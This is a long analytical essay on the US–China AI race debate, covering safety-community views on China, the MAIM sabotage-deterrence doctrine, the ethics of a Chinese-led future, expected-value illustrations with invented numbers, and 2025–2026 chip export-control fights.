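It is uncertain whether the gap is real. The evidence about Washington consists of rumours, one conference and some people's support for export controls, which Habryka and Dicentra interpreted differently. The evidence about the other side consists of members' impressions and a few small polls. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* reported a Forum poll with 39 votes, in which 13% never wanted AGI built, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately and 21% wanted one after a particular event or threshold. In total, 60%, or about 23 people, supported stopping in some circumstances, but the options did not mention China. If the gap is real, it has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

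**People learn more and change their minds.** Habryka had the impression that most people became more hawkish after spending time in Washington and working on policy. A newcomer there meets China specialists and officials with access to intelligence, and may learn that an agreement is harder to reach or easier to break than people in Oxford or Berkeley had assumed. But Toner studied Chinese AI in Beijing and came back sceptical of the race framing, so close study of China doesn't make everyone more hawkish. If learning is the cause, people who changed their minds should be able to name the facts that persuaded them, and should keep their new views after they leave Washington.

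**Soft views on China reduce influence.** This was Habryka's own best guess. He thought that seeming "pro-China" badly damaged a person's influence in policy work, especially if they also claimed that AI would soon be extremely powerful, and that people gradually took up the views that let them be heard. Toner's remark that hostility to China was among the few things American politicians agreed on makes the pressure plausible, but doesn't prove that anyone gave in to it. Anonymous answers could help show whether people privately hold softer views than they express, though not if they have come to believe what they say. The talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 offer another test. Calling for cooperation should now do less damage to a person's influence, so people who had merely adapted to the pressure should soften their views quickly, even if they have learned nothing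 new about China.

**Hawkish people choose policy work.** Someone who already sees China as the main danger has more reason to move to Washington than someone who expects alignment research to decide the outcome. CSET hired several people from intelligence and defence, who presumably already had views about China. The only survey evidence is indirect. Washington respondents to the EA Survey were unusually committed to effective altruism, which counts against their being mostly security professionals with a brief involvement in the movement, but committed effective altruists can also be hawks. Surveying policy fellows before they moved and again two years later would show how much of their hawkishness they brought with them and how much developed after they arrived.

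**Funders and AI companies may influence advocates' views on China.** Another commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* complained that most of the money, power and influence in effective altruism was behind racing to superintelligence "safely". People who hope for a grant from Open Philanthropy or a job at an AI company have a reason to avoid offending either. But Open Philanthropy's published reason for funding CSET was to make officials less fixated on technological superiority, which suggests it was not promoting hawkishness. Company influence also seems a weak explanation for views in Washington. One AI policy specialist wrote that criticising the companies became easier after spending time in London and Washington, where people had fewer ties to them than in the San Francisco Bay Area. If funders matter, staff who do similar jobs but have different funders should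 hold different views on China.

**Forum opinion may have moved after ChatGPT.** A user called AGB remembered "we need to beat China" as the mainstream position among effective altruists until just before ChatGPT's release, and suggested that policy staff had kept it for longer. AGB quoted an August 2022 essay in which Scott Alexander called China the biggest problem with slowing AI by regulation and asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI, Facebook or China got superintelligence. West did not remember it that way, perhaps because he spent more time with people who expected AI to end in catastrophe. Dickens noted that Alexander ends the passage by conceding that a deal with China might be easier than solving alignment. One essay can't settle what thousands of people thought, but this explanation is the easiest to check because forum posts are public and dated. A researcher could count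 the arguments for beating China before and after November 2022.

Unlike the others, AGB's explanation doesn't require policy staff to have become more hawkish. But counting posts would show only how the Forum changed, so a researcher would also need the Washington staff's views from 2022. The Rethink Priorities survey of AI governance specialists from that autumn might contain some of them.

Habryka's guess about incentives fits what outsiders know of Washington, and AGB's guess fits the timing. The thread gives no good reason to prefer either. Its participants also disagreed about how bad a future led by China would be, a moral question that more information about Washington would not resolve.

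### A government project on safety grounds

Some people worried about AI thought a government project might be an improvement. In one online discussion, a participant argued that much of the danger comes from competition between American companies, and that a company alarmed by its own model can do little except appeal to the government. The participant thought officials running a single project could slow it down themselves, guard the model better and negotiate with other states.

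Others in the discussion expected the opposite. One predicted that a project founded to beat China would mostly consist of subsidies to industry, and that it would gain enough momentum to continue in secret once the work became dangerous. The commission's reliance on contracts makes the prediction about subsidies look reasonable. Another participant thought waiting was better because a project started later might have safer aims from the beginning.

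### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued against the Manhattan Project idea on the grounds that it assumes rivals won't interfere. China would expect to be dominated if the project worked, or to suffer with everyone else if America lost control of the superintelligence, so it would have strong reason to stop the project first. The paper also argued that a huge complex of chips would be hard to hide and easy to attack.

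They called the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought that great powers were already close to it. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage it, first with spies and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, with physical strikes on data centres. Because each side expects this, neither should try to dominate. They wanted governments to make the stand-off more stable, for example by stating which acts would provoke a response and by building data centres away from cities. The rest of their strategy was meant to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and make America less dependent on Taiwanese factories.

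The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a government to act early, based on a judgment about how close a rival's software is to a threshold that nobody has defined. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless training run. If the government missed a breakthrough, perhaps an algorithm that needs far fewer chips, it would be too late for deterrence. Sabotage would only delay a developer that has copies of the model elsewhere, and a strike on American or Chinese soil could start the war that the doctrine is meant to prevent.

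### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, by contrast, argued against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, which appeared around the turn of 2025. Futerman had earlier criticised Aschenbrenner on the EA Forum as GideonF. Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' main premise, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know it, but argue that this premise makes racing self-defeating. A rival facing permanent defeat might go to war, a hurried developer is more likely to lose control of its system, and a government or company that did win would have enough power to escape democratic checks at home. If the premise is false, there is much less reason to race.

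They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too, and races only because it fears that the other won't. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint are worthless unless breaking them is punished.

The difference depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much Washington values restraint by both sides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington values winning safely at 100, verified restraint by both sides at 80 and catastrophe at zero. If China holds back, racing is worth 100 multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 90, so Washington should race, but with a 30% risk it is worth 70, so Washington should keep the agreement. Kuiken and Katzke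 could therefore accept the same description of superintelligence and still disagree, if one of them thinks the danger is small or values a shared future with the Chinese government at much less than 80.

Even when both sides prefer restraint, each needs to know that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think that governments could verify an agreement, largely because frontier training needs so much hardware. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the same hardware being visible to spies and vulnerable to attack. Both plans become harder to carry out if better algorithms let a small, hidden data centre do the work of a large one.

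## Can impartial ethics favour an American lead?

Whether racing is worth the risk depends partly on how bad it would be if China won. A moral cosmopolitan has to ask how everyone, not only Americans, would fare if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) dominated the future, including people in China and people not yet born. OscarD (2025) considered this question in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* and concluded that an American-led future would be better.

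The essay, from Oscar Delaney's Substack, appeared on the EA Forum on 22 October 2025. The Cipher Brief's page *Oscar Delaney* lists him as a researcher on AI and national security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He is not American, but he has many American friends and finds Australia culturally closer to the United States than to China. He wanted to know whether his preference for an American lead was "just selfish".

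### Comfortable lives, less moral progress

OscarD reasons mostly as a utilitarian, adding up the welfare of everyone who might ever live, so he discounts several familiar complaints about the Party. He expects almost everyone in a Chinese-led future to be culturally Han Chinese, because the government would have assimilated minorities or left them out of space settlement. The persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would then be a tiny part of a total that includes trillions of people.

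This argument is uncomfortable, since it makes persecution matter less partly because the persecution succeeded. OscarD acknowledges that the picture gets considerably worse for anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake, as many cosmopolitans do.

He also thinks repression might ease. Governments police speech because they fear losing power, and a government with superintelligence might have nothing to fear from dissidents. But he notes that dictatorships have rarely relaxed once they felt secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. He expects superintelligence to make central planning far more competent and to prevent another disaster like the Great Leap Forward. He tentatively concludes that the average person's welfare would be "fairly high".

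He worries mainly that a comfortable future could still fall far short of the best one. If civilisation spreads across the universe, the gap between a good future and an excellent one could be enormous. Over recent centuries people have come to give more weight to the interests of women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations, and his impression is that most of these changes began in the West. He expects liberal societies to keep finding their moral mistakes, because they tolerate people with strange ideas. In a Chinese-led future, one or a few Party leaders would probably hold nearly all the power.

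OscarD also thinks a Chinese lead would make misalignment more likely. Fewer people in China seem to understand the danger well. Since the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries rushing and neither able to stop for safety work, while an American lead could be wider. He grants that Beijing might lower the risk by merging its AI companies into a single project, which would end the race between them, but he thinks the effect would be weak. He could not tell which country's lead would make war more likely.

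Some evidence counts against his view of Chinese safety work. Joseph Chu, a commenter on the essay, pointed to an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton described meeting a Politburo member who took AI takeover very seriously. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that a party so concerned with keeping power has a strong motive to stop any machine that might threaten it. The motive is believable, but officials would also have to hear about the problem in time. The post concedes that Chinese staff might hide bad news from their superiors, and that someone who went public would probably be punished.

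### A government or a people

Some of OscarD's evidence is about Chinese society and gives little indication of what the Party would do with AI. He mentions that China ranked last of 24 large countries for charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP against 1.44% in the United States, though he puts little weight on this figure. Chu replied that scandals at the Red Cross had put donors off, and that many people in China expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere. Another commenter, Kiara, asked for evidence that moral philosophy was stronger in the West, and OscarD admitted that the claim was "vibes-based".

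OscarD's comparison with Taiwan is much better. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage, but it is democratic, and he rates it well ahead of the mainland on liberalism and openness to new moral ideas. He infers that the problem is the system of government and has little to do with "Chinese values". Taiwan was also a dictatorship within living memory, so a government's character can change. A commenter called titotal similarly pointed out that Beijing's leaders have changed their outlook several times in a century. OscarD answered that superintelligence could let rulers make their values permanent, which, if true, would also apply to rulers in Washington.

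Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician long active in effective altruism, thought the essay should have covered the leaders themselves. If a few people end up with most of the power, it matters whether they would use new technology to become wiser, and how they decide what to do when unsure. The essay has almost nothing on this, for Xi Jinping or for any American president.

The distinction between a government and its citizens also affects how people should talk. One EA Forum user would much rather see an American AI executive than Xi in control of AGI, but still objected to the phrase "I hope China doesn't develop AI before the US!" The user compared it to calling Russia evil when one means Putin, and said it could turn fear of a government into dislike of a people.

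Most people live in neither the United States nor China, and an impartial comparison has to include them. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system and doesn't find the American answer obviously better. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *About the US vs. China argument* argued that foreign policy is the better guide here, because someone who lives far from both countries is more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. The reply was that today's foreign policy might not predict how either government would behave once it had powerful AI. That objection is fair, but it also weakens predictions based on the Chinese Communist Party's domestic record.

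### How much worse a Chinese-led future might be

People who think a Chinese-led future would be terrible usually fear permanent dictatorship. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI could soon let governments repress their citizens "at unprecedented scale". In a passage quoted in *China Derangement Syndrome*, Dario Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's fear that AI would free dictators from relying on human enforcers. One contributor to the EA Forum thread *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to develop AGI before China does?* judged China more likely than the United States to create a permanent worldwide dictatorship, citing its pandemic lockdowns and its limits on speech and privacy. The contributor still wanted cooperation with Beijing and opposed racing by "unethical or dangerous means".

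Scott Alexander took nearly the opposite view in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, which he wrote while Joe Biden was president. He argued that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. He also expected so much wealth that any ruler who was "not actively a sadist" could let everyone live well at almost no cost. Alexander thought Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all met that standard. He concluded that the choice between them did not matter enough to justify lowering humanity's chance of survival.

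Alexander's reasoning assumes that governments repress people only out of fear. They also persecute people out of conviction, and wealth doesn't stop that. But his argument still counts against treating Chinese control as equivalent to extinction. In the 2024 dispute over the AGI Manhattan Project, one participant suggested that many hawks see the two as equally bad, and would therefore race even at some risk of losing control of AI. Another found this view unreasonable, because "presumably China's values include humans existing and having mostly good experiences."

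Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, went further. In the most popular comment on OscarD's essay, he said that he was "pretty torn" and might slightly prefer a Chinese-led future, despite his family's history with the Party. OscarD had noted that longtermism and utilitarianism are more common in the West. Dai answered that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is also more common there, and has far more followers than those views. He also worried that groups in the West might use AI to set up independent colonies under whatever rules they liked. He considered both futures extremely risky if the transition to advanced AI comes soon.

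Four months later, David Althaus reported survey results that count against Dai's first point. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, everlasting punishment for some people, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Only 1,084 of the 2,980 participants passed checks for careless or dishonest answers, and Dai suspected that the Chinese sample was still noisier than the American one. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, replied that the headline figures barely changed when she put the excluded people back. Even so, a gap this small in an online survey is weak evidence about who would control a superintelligence or what they would believe.

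### Concentrated power in American hands

OscarD compares a future under Party leaders with one under a liberal democracy. Kevin Xia asked in the comments whether the United States would still be a liberal democracy after it built AGI. OscarD agreed the risk was "very real" and that AI could make it worse, but he still thought a country that might lose its democracy was a better choice than one that had never been a democracy.

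That answer works only if the path to an American lead leaves American democracy mostly intact. A commenter on the LessWrong post called that expectation doubly naive. American presidents and Chinese Party leaders have both spent their careers seeking power, and either might use controllable AGI to keep it. A crash programme would increase the danger by secretly giving a small group control of the world's most powerful technology during what its leaders regarded as an emergency. Private control might be no better. The post predicts "a less bad hell" in which American AI entrenches an oligarchy, because the United States already shares its wealth so unequally.

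Chu thought the nominally communist Party might distribute the benefits of AI more evenly than American companies would. OscarD wasn't convinced, because people in China can't vote their rulers out and their government might neglect them once their labour was worthless. The same could happen to American workers if elections stopped mattering.

The question is harder to answer over long periods. A contributor to the Forum thread who grew up in Hong Kong pointed out that if a system has a 99% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving 459 periods is below 1%. A democracy with a small yearly risk of collapse is therefore likely to collapse eventually, unless something makes it safer over time. Dictatorships fail too, but one that used AI to prevent revolts might last much longer than past ones, whichever country it started in. On this count, an American lead is better only if it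 makes lasting dictatorship less likely.

### An illustrative calculation

Holden Karnofsky distinguishes a "competition frame", in which the main question is who develops AGI, from a "caution frame", in which the main question is whether they do it carefully. A decision about racing needs both frames, and the simple arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show how they combine.

Suppose an American-led future is worth 1, a Chinese-led one is worth C, and one in which misaligned AI takes over is worth 0. Without a race, the risk of misalignment is 10%. If alignment succeeds, the United States leads with 70% probability and China with 30%. A race raises the risk of misalignment to 15%, but it also raises the American chance of leading to 90%. The expected values are:

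- No race: 0.90 × (0.7 + 0.3C)
- Race: 0.85 × (0.9 + 0.1C)

If C is 0.8, racing has a lower expected value than the alternative, 0.833 against 0.846. If C is 0.2, racing has the higher expected value, 0.782 against 0.684. The two options are equal when C is about 0.73. So a person could believe that a Chinese-led future would be a quarter worse than an American-led one and still have an impartial reason to oppose this race.

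OscarD argues well enough that C is below 1, but he doesn't show that it is far enough below 1 to justify racing. When Kiara asked how sure he was, he said he was fairly confident an American-led future would be better by his values but "quite uncertain how large this effect is". Another commenter, Arepo, wished more people would consider that the Chinese government could be worse for welfare than most liberal democracies and that the tension from trying to beat it could still do more harm than losing would.

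An American-led future could also fall short of the best one, so the astronomical differences OscarD describes need not push C close to zero. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and a merely good one is worth 1. If an American-led world has a 20% chance of reaching the best future and a Chinese-led world has a 10% chance, their average values are 20.8 and 10.9, so C is about 0.52 and racing is the better choice. If the Chinese-led world's chance is 16%, C is about 0.81 and racing is the worse choice. Making the best future a million times better hardly changes these ratios. They depend mainly on how much likelier the American-led world is to reach the best future, and OscarD's only evidence on that is his general impressions of the two societies.

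The result also depends on assumptions unrelated to C. Each row of the table changes one thing in the original example.

| Change | Racing is better if C is below |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 |
| Misalignment is 10 points likelier when China leads | 0.82 |
| Racing raises the American chance of leading only to 80% | 0.50 |
| Racing adds a 3-point risk of a war that leaves a future worth 0 | 0.57 |
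| Racing lowers the value of an American-led future to 0.9 | 0.32 |
| The leader spends its lead on safety, so racing carries a 12% risk of misalignment | 0.89 |
| The leader spends its lead on safety, so racing carries a 10% risk of misalignment | 1 |
| Alignment is hard, with a risk of 80% without a race and 85% with one | −0.11 |

The second row uses OscarD's claim about Chinese safety work, which makes racing somewhat more attractive. Concentrated power has a larger effect and makes racing less attractive. If racing reduces the value of an American-led future by a tenth, perhaps because a crash programme weakens the checks on a president, racing is worthwhile only if a Chinese-led future would be worth less than a third as much as an American-led one without a race. If the reduction is more than about 18%, racing is worse than not racing even if a Chinese-led future would be worth nothing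 (C = 0).

### Spending a lead on safety

People who want an American lead for safety's sake don't accept that racing must make misalignment more likely. Aschenbrenner expected a country with a comfortable lead to use some of it to proceed more cautiously, and OscarD reasons similarly.

If the leader's caution brings the risk in a race back down to 10%, racing is the better choice whenever C is below 1. If there is only an even chance that the leader slows down, and the risk otherwise stays at 15%, the average risk is 12.5% and the break-even value of C is about 0.86. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on the prediction that the leader will slow down. OscarD himself doubts this, adding in brackets that whether the Americans would really do so "is another question".

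*Want to win the AGI race?* argues that a developer who can't show that its system is safe won't be able to use it, so anyone who wants to beat China will need better alignment research anyway. That is probably true of products that customers and regulators can refuse. The argument is less convincing for a government that believes its rival is weeks away from the same system, because that government might accept much weaker assurance of safety.

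The same arithmetic helps explain why OscarD endorsed chip restrictions but did not call for a crash programme. If denying China chips raised the chance of an American lead to 90% without adding to the risk of misalignment, it would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a Chinese-led future even slightly worse. This assumes that controls lengthen the American lead, which is disputed, that they don't ruin the chance of an agreement or make war more likely, and that American developers don't use the longer lead to go faster.

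### If alignment is hard

All these comparisons assume a fairly small risk of misalignment. Many people in AI safety think the risk is much larger. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The Hopium Wars* that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If so, the country that builds it first won't control it, and that country's values will hardly matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the contest to monkeys fighting over who gets to eat a poisoned banana first. David Manheim described the race on the EA Forum as a game of chicken, and said he didn't care which side was "hitting the accelerator" when he was stuck in one of the cars.

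Alexander added that the scenario that gives the strongest reason to race also gives the strongest reason to fear AI. Like Toner, he thought a short lead would be decisive only if AI could rapidly improve itself. But then its makers would have no time to find and fix its faults at each stage, and he thought they would almost certainly lose control of it. If progress is slower, the country in second place can copy the technology and catch up, as countries did with cars and computers. This argument overlooks advantages that build up gradually. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought that an industrial or military edge could still matter a great deal without a sudden takeoff.

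In the last row of the table, racing again adds five percentage points to the risk of misalignment, but this cuts the chance of success from 20% to 15%, a loss of a quarter. In the original example, the same five points cut it by only an eighteenth. Racing is now the worse choice even if a Chinese-led future is worth nothing. Who wins also matters much less in absolute terms. With C at 0.2, raising the American chance of leading from 70% to 90%, at no extra risk, is worth 0.144 in the original example and 0.032 here.

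This result depends on the proportion by which racing cuts the chance that alignment succeeds, not on the high risk alone. If alignment were hard but racing made it no harder, the American lead would still be worth having, though worth less. With these odds of each country leading, racing is the worse choice for any value of C from zero up if it cuts the chance of success by more than about 22%.

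The belief that a Chinese-led future would be worse than no future at all can still justify racing when alignment is hard. If C is −0.5, racing comes out ahead in the last example, 0.128 to 0.110. Someone would have to expect enormous suffering to set C that low, and would also have to think such suffering much less likely under American control. Dai feared harm of that kind, in the form of eternal punishment, but worried about it more in the West. OscarD, who favours the American side, expects people in a Chinese-led future to live fairly well.

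## The fights over chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

Denying China chips did well in the calculation above because it might secure an American lead without making American developers less careful. In 2025 and 2026 the US government tried denial, sales and several policies in between, so there is now some evidence to test the theory. In under two years, Biden made one major decision on AI chips and Trump made four, some restricting sales to China and others allowing them.

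### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The Biden administration published its last big chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule extended limits on AI chips to dozens of countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third parties. It exempted about two dozen close allies but not Poland or Estonia, and Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) quotes one European official's reaction as "W.T.F." Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

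Trump's own policy changed just as quickly. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay under the limits the government set in 2023. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. In early December 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and Republican senators in Washington, and Congress dropped the act from the final version of the annual defence bill. Within weeks the administration cleared sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

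The H200 decision took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and weaker chips, and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). An exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American order, an independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance, and the Chinese buyer must keep unauthorised users out. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

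That cap is looser than it looks because it counts each product separately. If American companies bought a chip in large numbers and then moved on to a better one, the exporter could send many of the older chips to China. The cap therefore doesn't fix the ratio between the two countries' total computing power, which is what matters for a lead.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that none had shipped by then. Sales stayed low partly because of Beijing. Nvidia told American regulators in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), and the company's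 revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The decision to allow these sales, the most disputed of the period, may have led to very few shipments.

### Rented chips and a scandal at Nvidia

Chinese developers could also rent time on American chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, without importing any. The Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026 it reversed that position. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies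 disagreed about issuing it.

The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Six months earlier, the same department had approved more than a thousand times that many chips for buyers inside China.

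The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a foreign data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips unless the customer is an American company.

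Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, of helping restricted chips reach China.

### The bills in Congress

Huang's return renewed the push for several bills that members of both parties wanted to attach to the 2027 defence bill. The table draws on The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* and, for the bills' revised texts, on Lau and colleagues and on Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*.

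| Bill | What it would do | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block licences for advanced chips; the updated text permanently bans sales of the most advanced ones to China | A president can loosen controls alone |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on exported chips and reports of diversion or tampering | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking tools and their servicing, and extend US rules if they don't | China building its own advanced chips |
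| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department authority over rented computing power | Overseas data centres |

The Remote Access Security Act would still matter after the November rule. The Commerce Department had asked for that law, which suggests it doubted whether existing law was enough, and a company challenging the rule in court could cite that request.

The defence bill was the obvious place for chip restrictions because Congress passes one every year. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. On 12 November Senate negotiators still had no deal on the chip provisions. By the end of the month the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions, and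 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said new limits were very likely. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which gives Republicans a reason to settle the terms before then.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know how he had boosted profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A few days earlier, Nvidia had softened its position, saying it was open to supporting limits on exports to American adversaries and would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking software.

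### Safety advocates and congressional hawks

The hawks in Congress mostly argued for chip controls for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. In January 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House China committee, warned that Beijing wanted the best chips for its military and to surveil and persecute Uyghurs. He had joined the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, in urging the Commerce Department to go ahead with the diffusion rule. After Huang's testimony, Moolenaar complained in a statement that Nvidia had "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

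Some safety groups wanted the same measures because they hoped a lead would leave room for caution. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards, publicly supported the GAIN AI Act. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should know where advanced chips are. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that he had heard location verification for chips was one of the next things AI safety advocates would ask for. Location verification is the main requirement of the Chip Security Act. Safety advocates have an extra reason to support it, because a government that can locate chips is better placed to verify compliance with an agreement about them.

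Other safety groups did not seek an American lead. The campaign group PauseAI says on its website that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. MIRI's draft treaty likewise depends on Chinese consent. Kokotajlo seemed willing to see the controls either enforced or repealed. Some prominent members of the safety community and several Washington organisations backed export controls, but not everyone in the community did.

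Nvidia treated the two groups as one opponent. When it attacked the GAIN AI Act in September 2025, it blamed the earlier diffusion rule on "doomer science fiction". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, also wanted American chips to become the world's standard, and he was hostile to safety advocates generally. But opinion on chip sales did not divide neatly by party or by views on safety. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had jointly warned Biden's team against "draconian restrictions" in January 2025.

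Both sides framed the issue as a race. Huang says in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "America must win the global AI competition". He wants the world's AI to run on American technology, with America getting the best chips first and in the largest numbers. A supporter of the AI OVERWATCH Act could accept nearly all of this and disagree only about how many chips China should get.

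In October 2026, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for chip controls (Stan 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). But on 12 November Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. In a policy document published around then, OpenAI argued on safety grounds that a chip advantage makes it easier for American developers to pace their work and gives governments time to strengthen oversight. Anthropic had publicly supported the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts. Both companies compete with Chinese developers for customers and need Nvidia's chips, so their support deserves the same suspicion as Nvidia's opposition.

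### How much time a chip advantage buys

The safety case for denying chips to China holds only if controls reduce the computing power available there, that reduction lengthens the American lead, and American developers use the lead to work on safety. Some advocates add that a shortage of chips in China gives Washington something to trade in negotiations.

Alexander's essay has the best-known estimate of the first two links. He puts America's total computing power at ten times China's and estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). He was addressing a different worry, that safety laws would make America lose. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that the testing might cost $25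 million on a training run costing at least $25 billion, or about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the cost closer to 1%, and he allowed another 1% for future rules. Together, these would reduce America's advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

If a tenfold increase in computing power takes one to two years, a drop in America's advantage from 10 to 9.8 shortens its lead by three to six days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that America has ten units of computing power and China has one, and that chip sales give China one more. America's advantage falls from 10 to 5, and its lead shrinks from 12–24 months to about 8–17. On Alexander's terms, then, large chip sales could shorten America's lead by months, while the safety laws that some politicians call a gift to China would shorten it by days. Whether 880,000 licensed chips would be enough to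 double China's total depends on how much computing power it already has, which outsiders don't know well.

The tenfold figure doesn't prove that the controls worked. Alexander attributes America's advantage to better chips from Nvidia, TSMC's ability to make them in quantity, and spending by companies like Google and Microsoft that is unmatched in China. Much of that advantage would exist without the controls. They account only for the part of the gap that China would have closed by buying more chips, which nobody can observe directly. That part probably isn't zero, because Chinese companies lined up for H200 licences and others rented chips abroad.

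### Why Chinese models look closer

Comparisons of finished models suggest a shorter lead. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated from its index of benchmark results that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. AI Frontiers also found a gap of "only months". By Alexander's exchange rate between computing power and time, a seven-month lead would correspond to America having only two to four times as much computing power as China, not ten times.

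Several things could explain the mismatch, and they have different implications for policy:

- **The totals cover everything.** Alexander compares all the computing power in each country. American companies use a lot of theirs to serve customers, and split the rest between rivals who repeat each other's work. One Chinese developer with a large share of its country's chips can train a model closer to the frontier than the national ratio suggests.
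- **Ideas spread.** Alexander says himself that most advances in one country soon reach the other through diffusion or theft. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chip controls do little about either.
- **Some chips are missing from the count.** Smuggled chips and rented ones in Malaysia add to what Chinese developers can use, but an estimate of computing power inside China may leave them out.
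- **Benchmarks show only part of a model's ability.** A developer can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. American companies also keep some of their best systems private for months, so public results can understate their lead.

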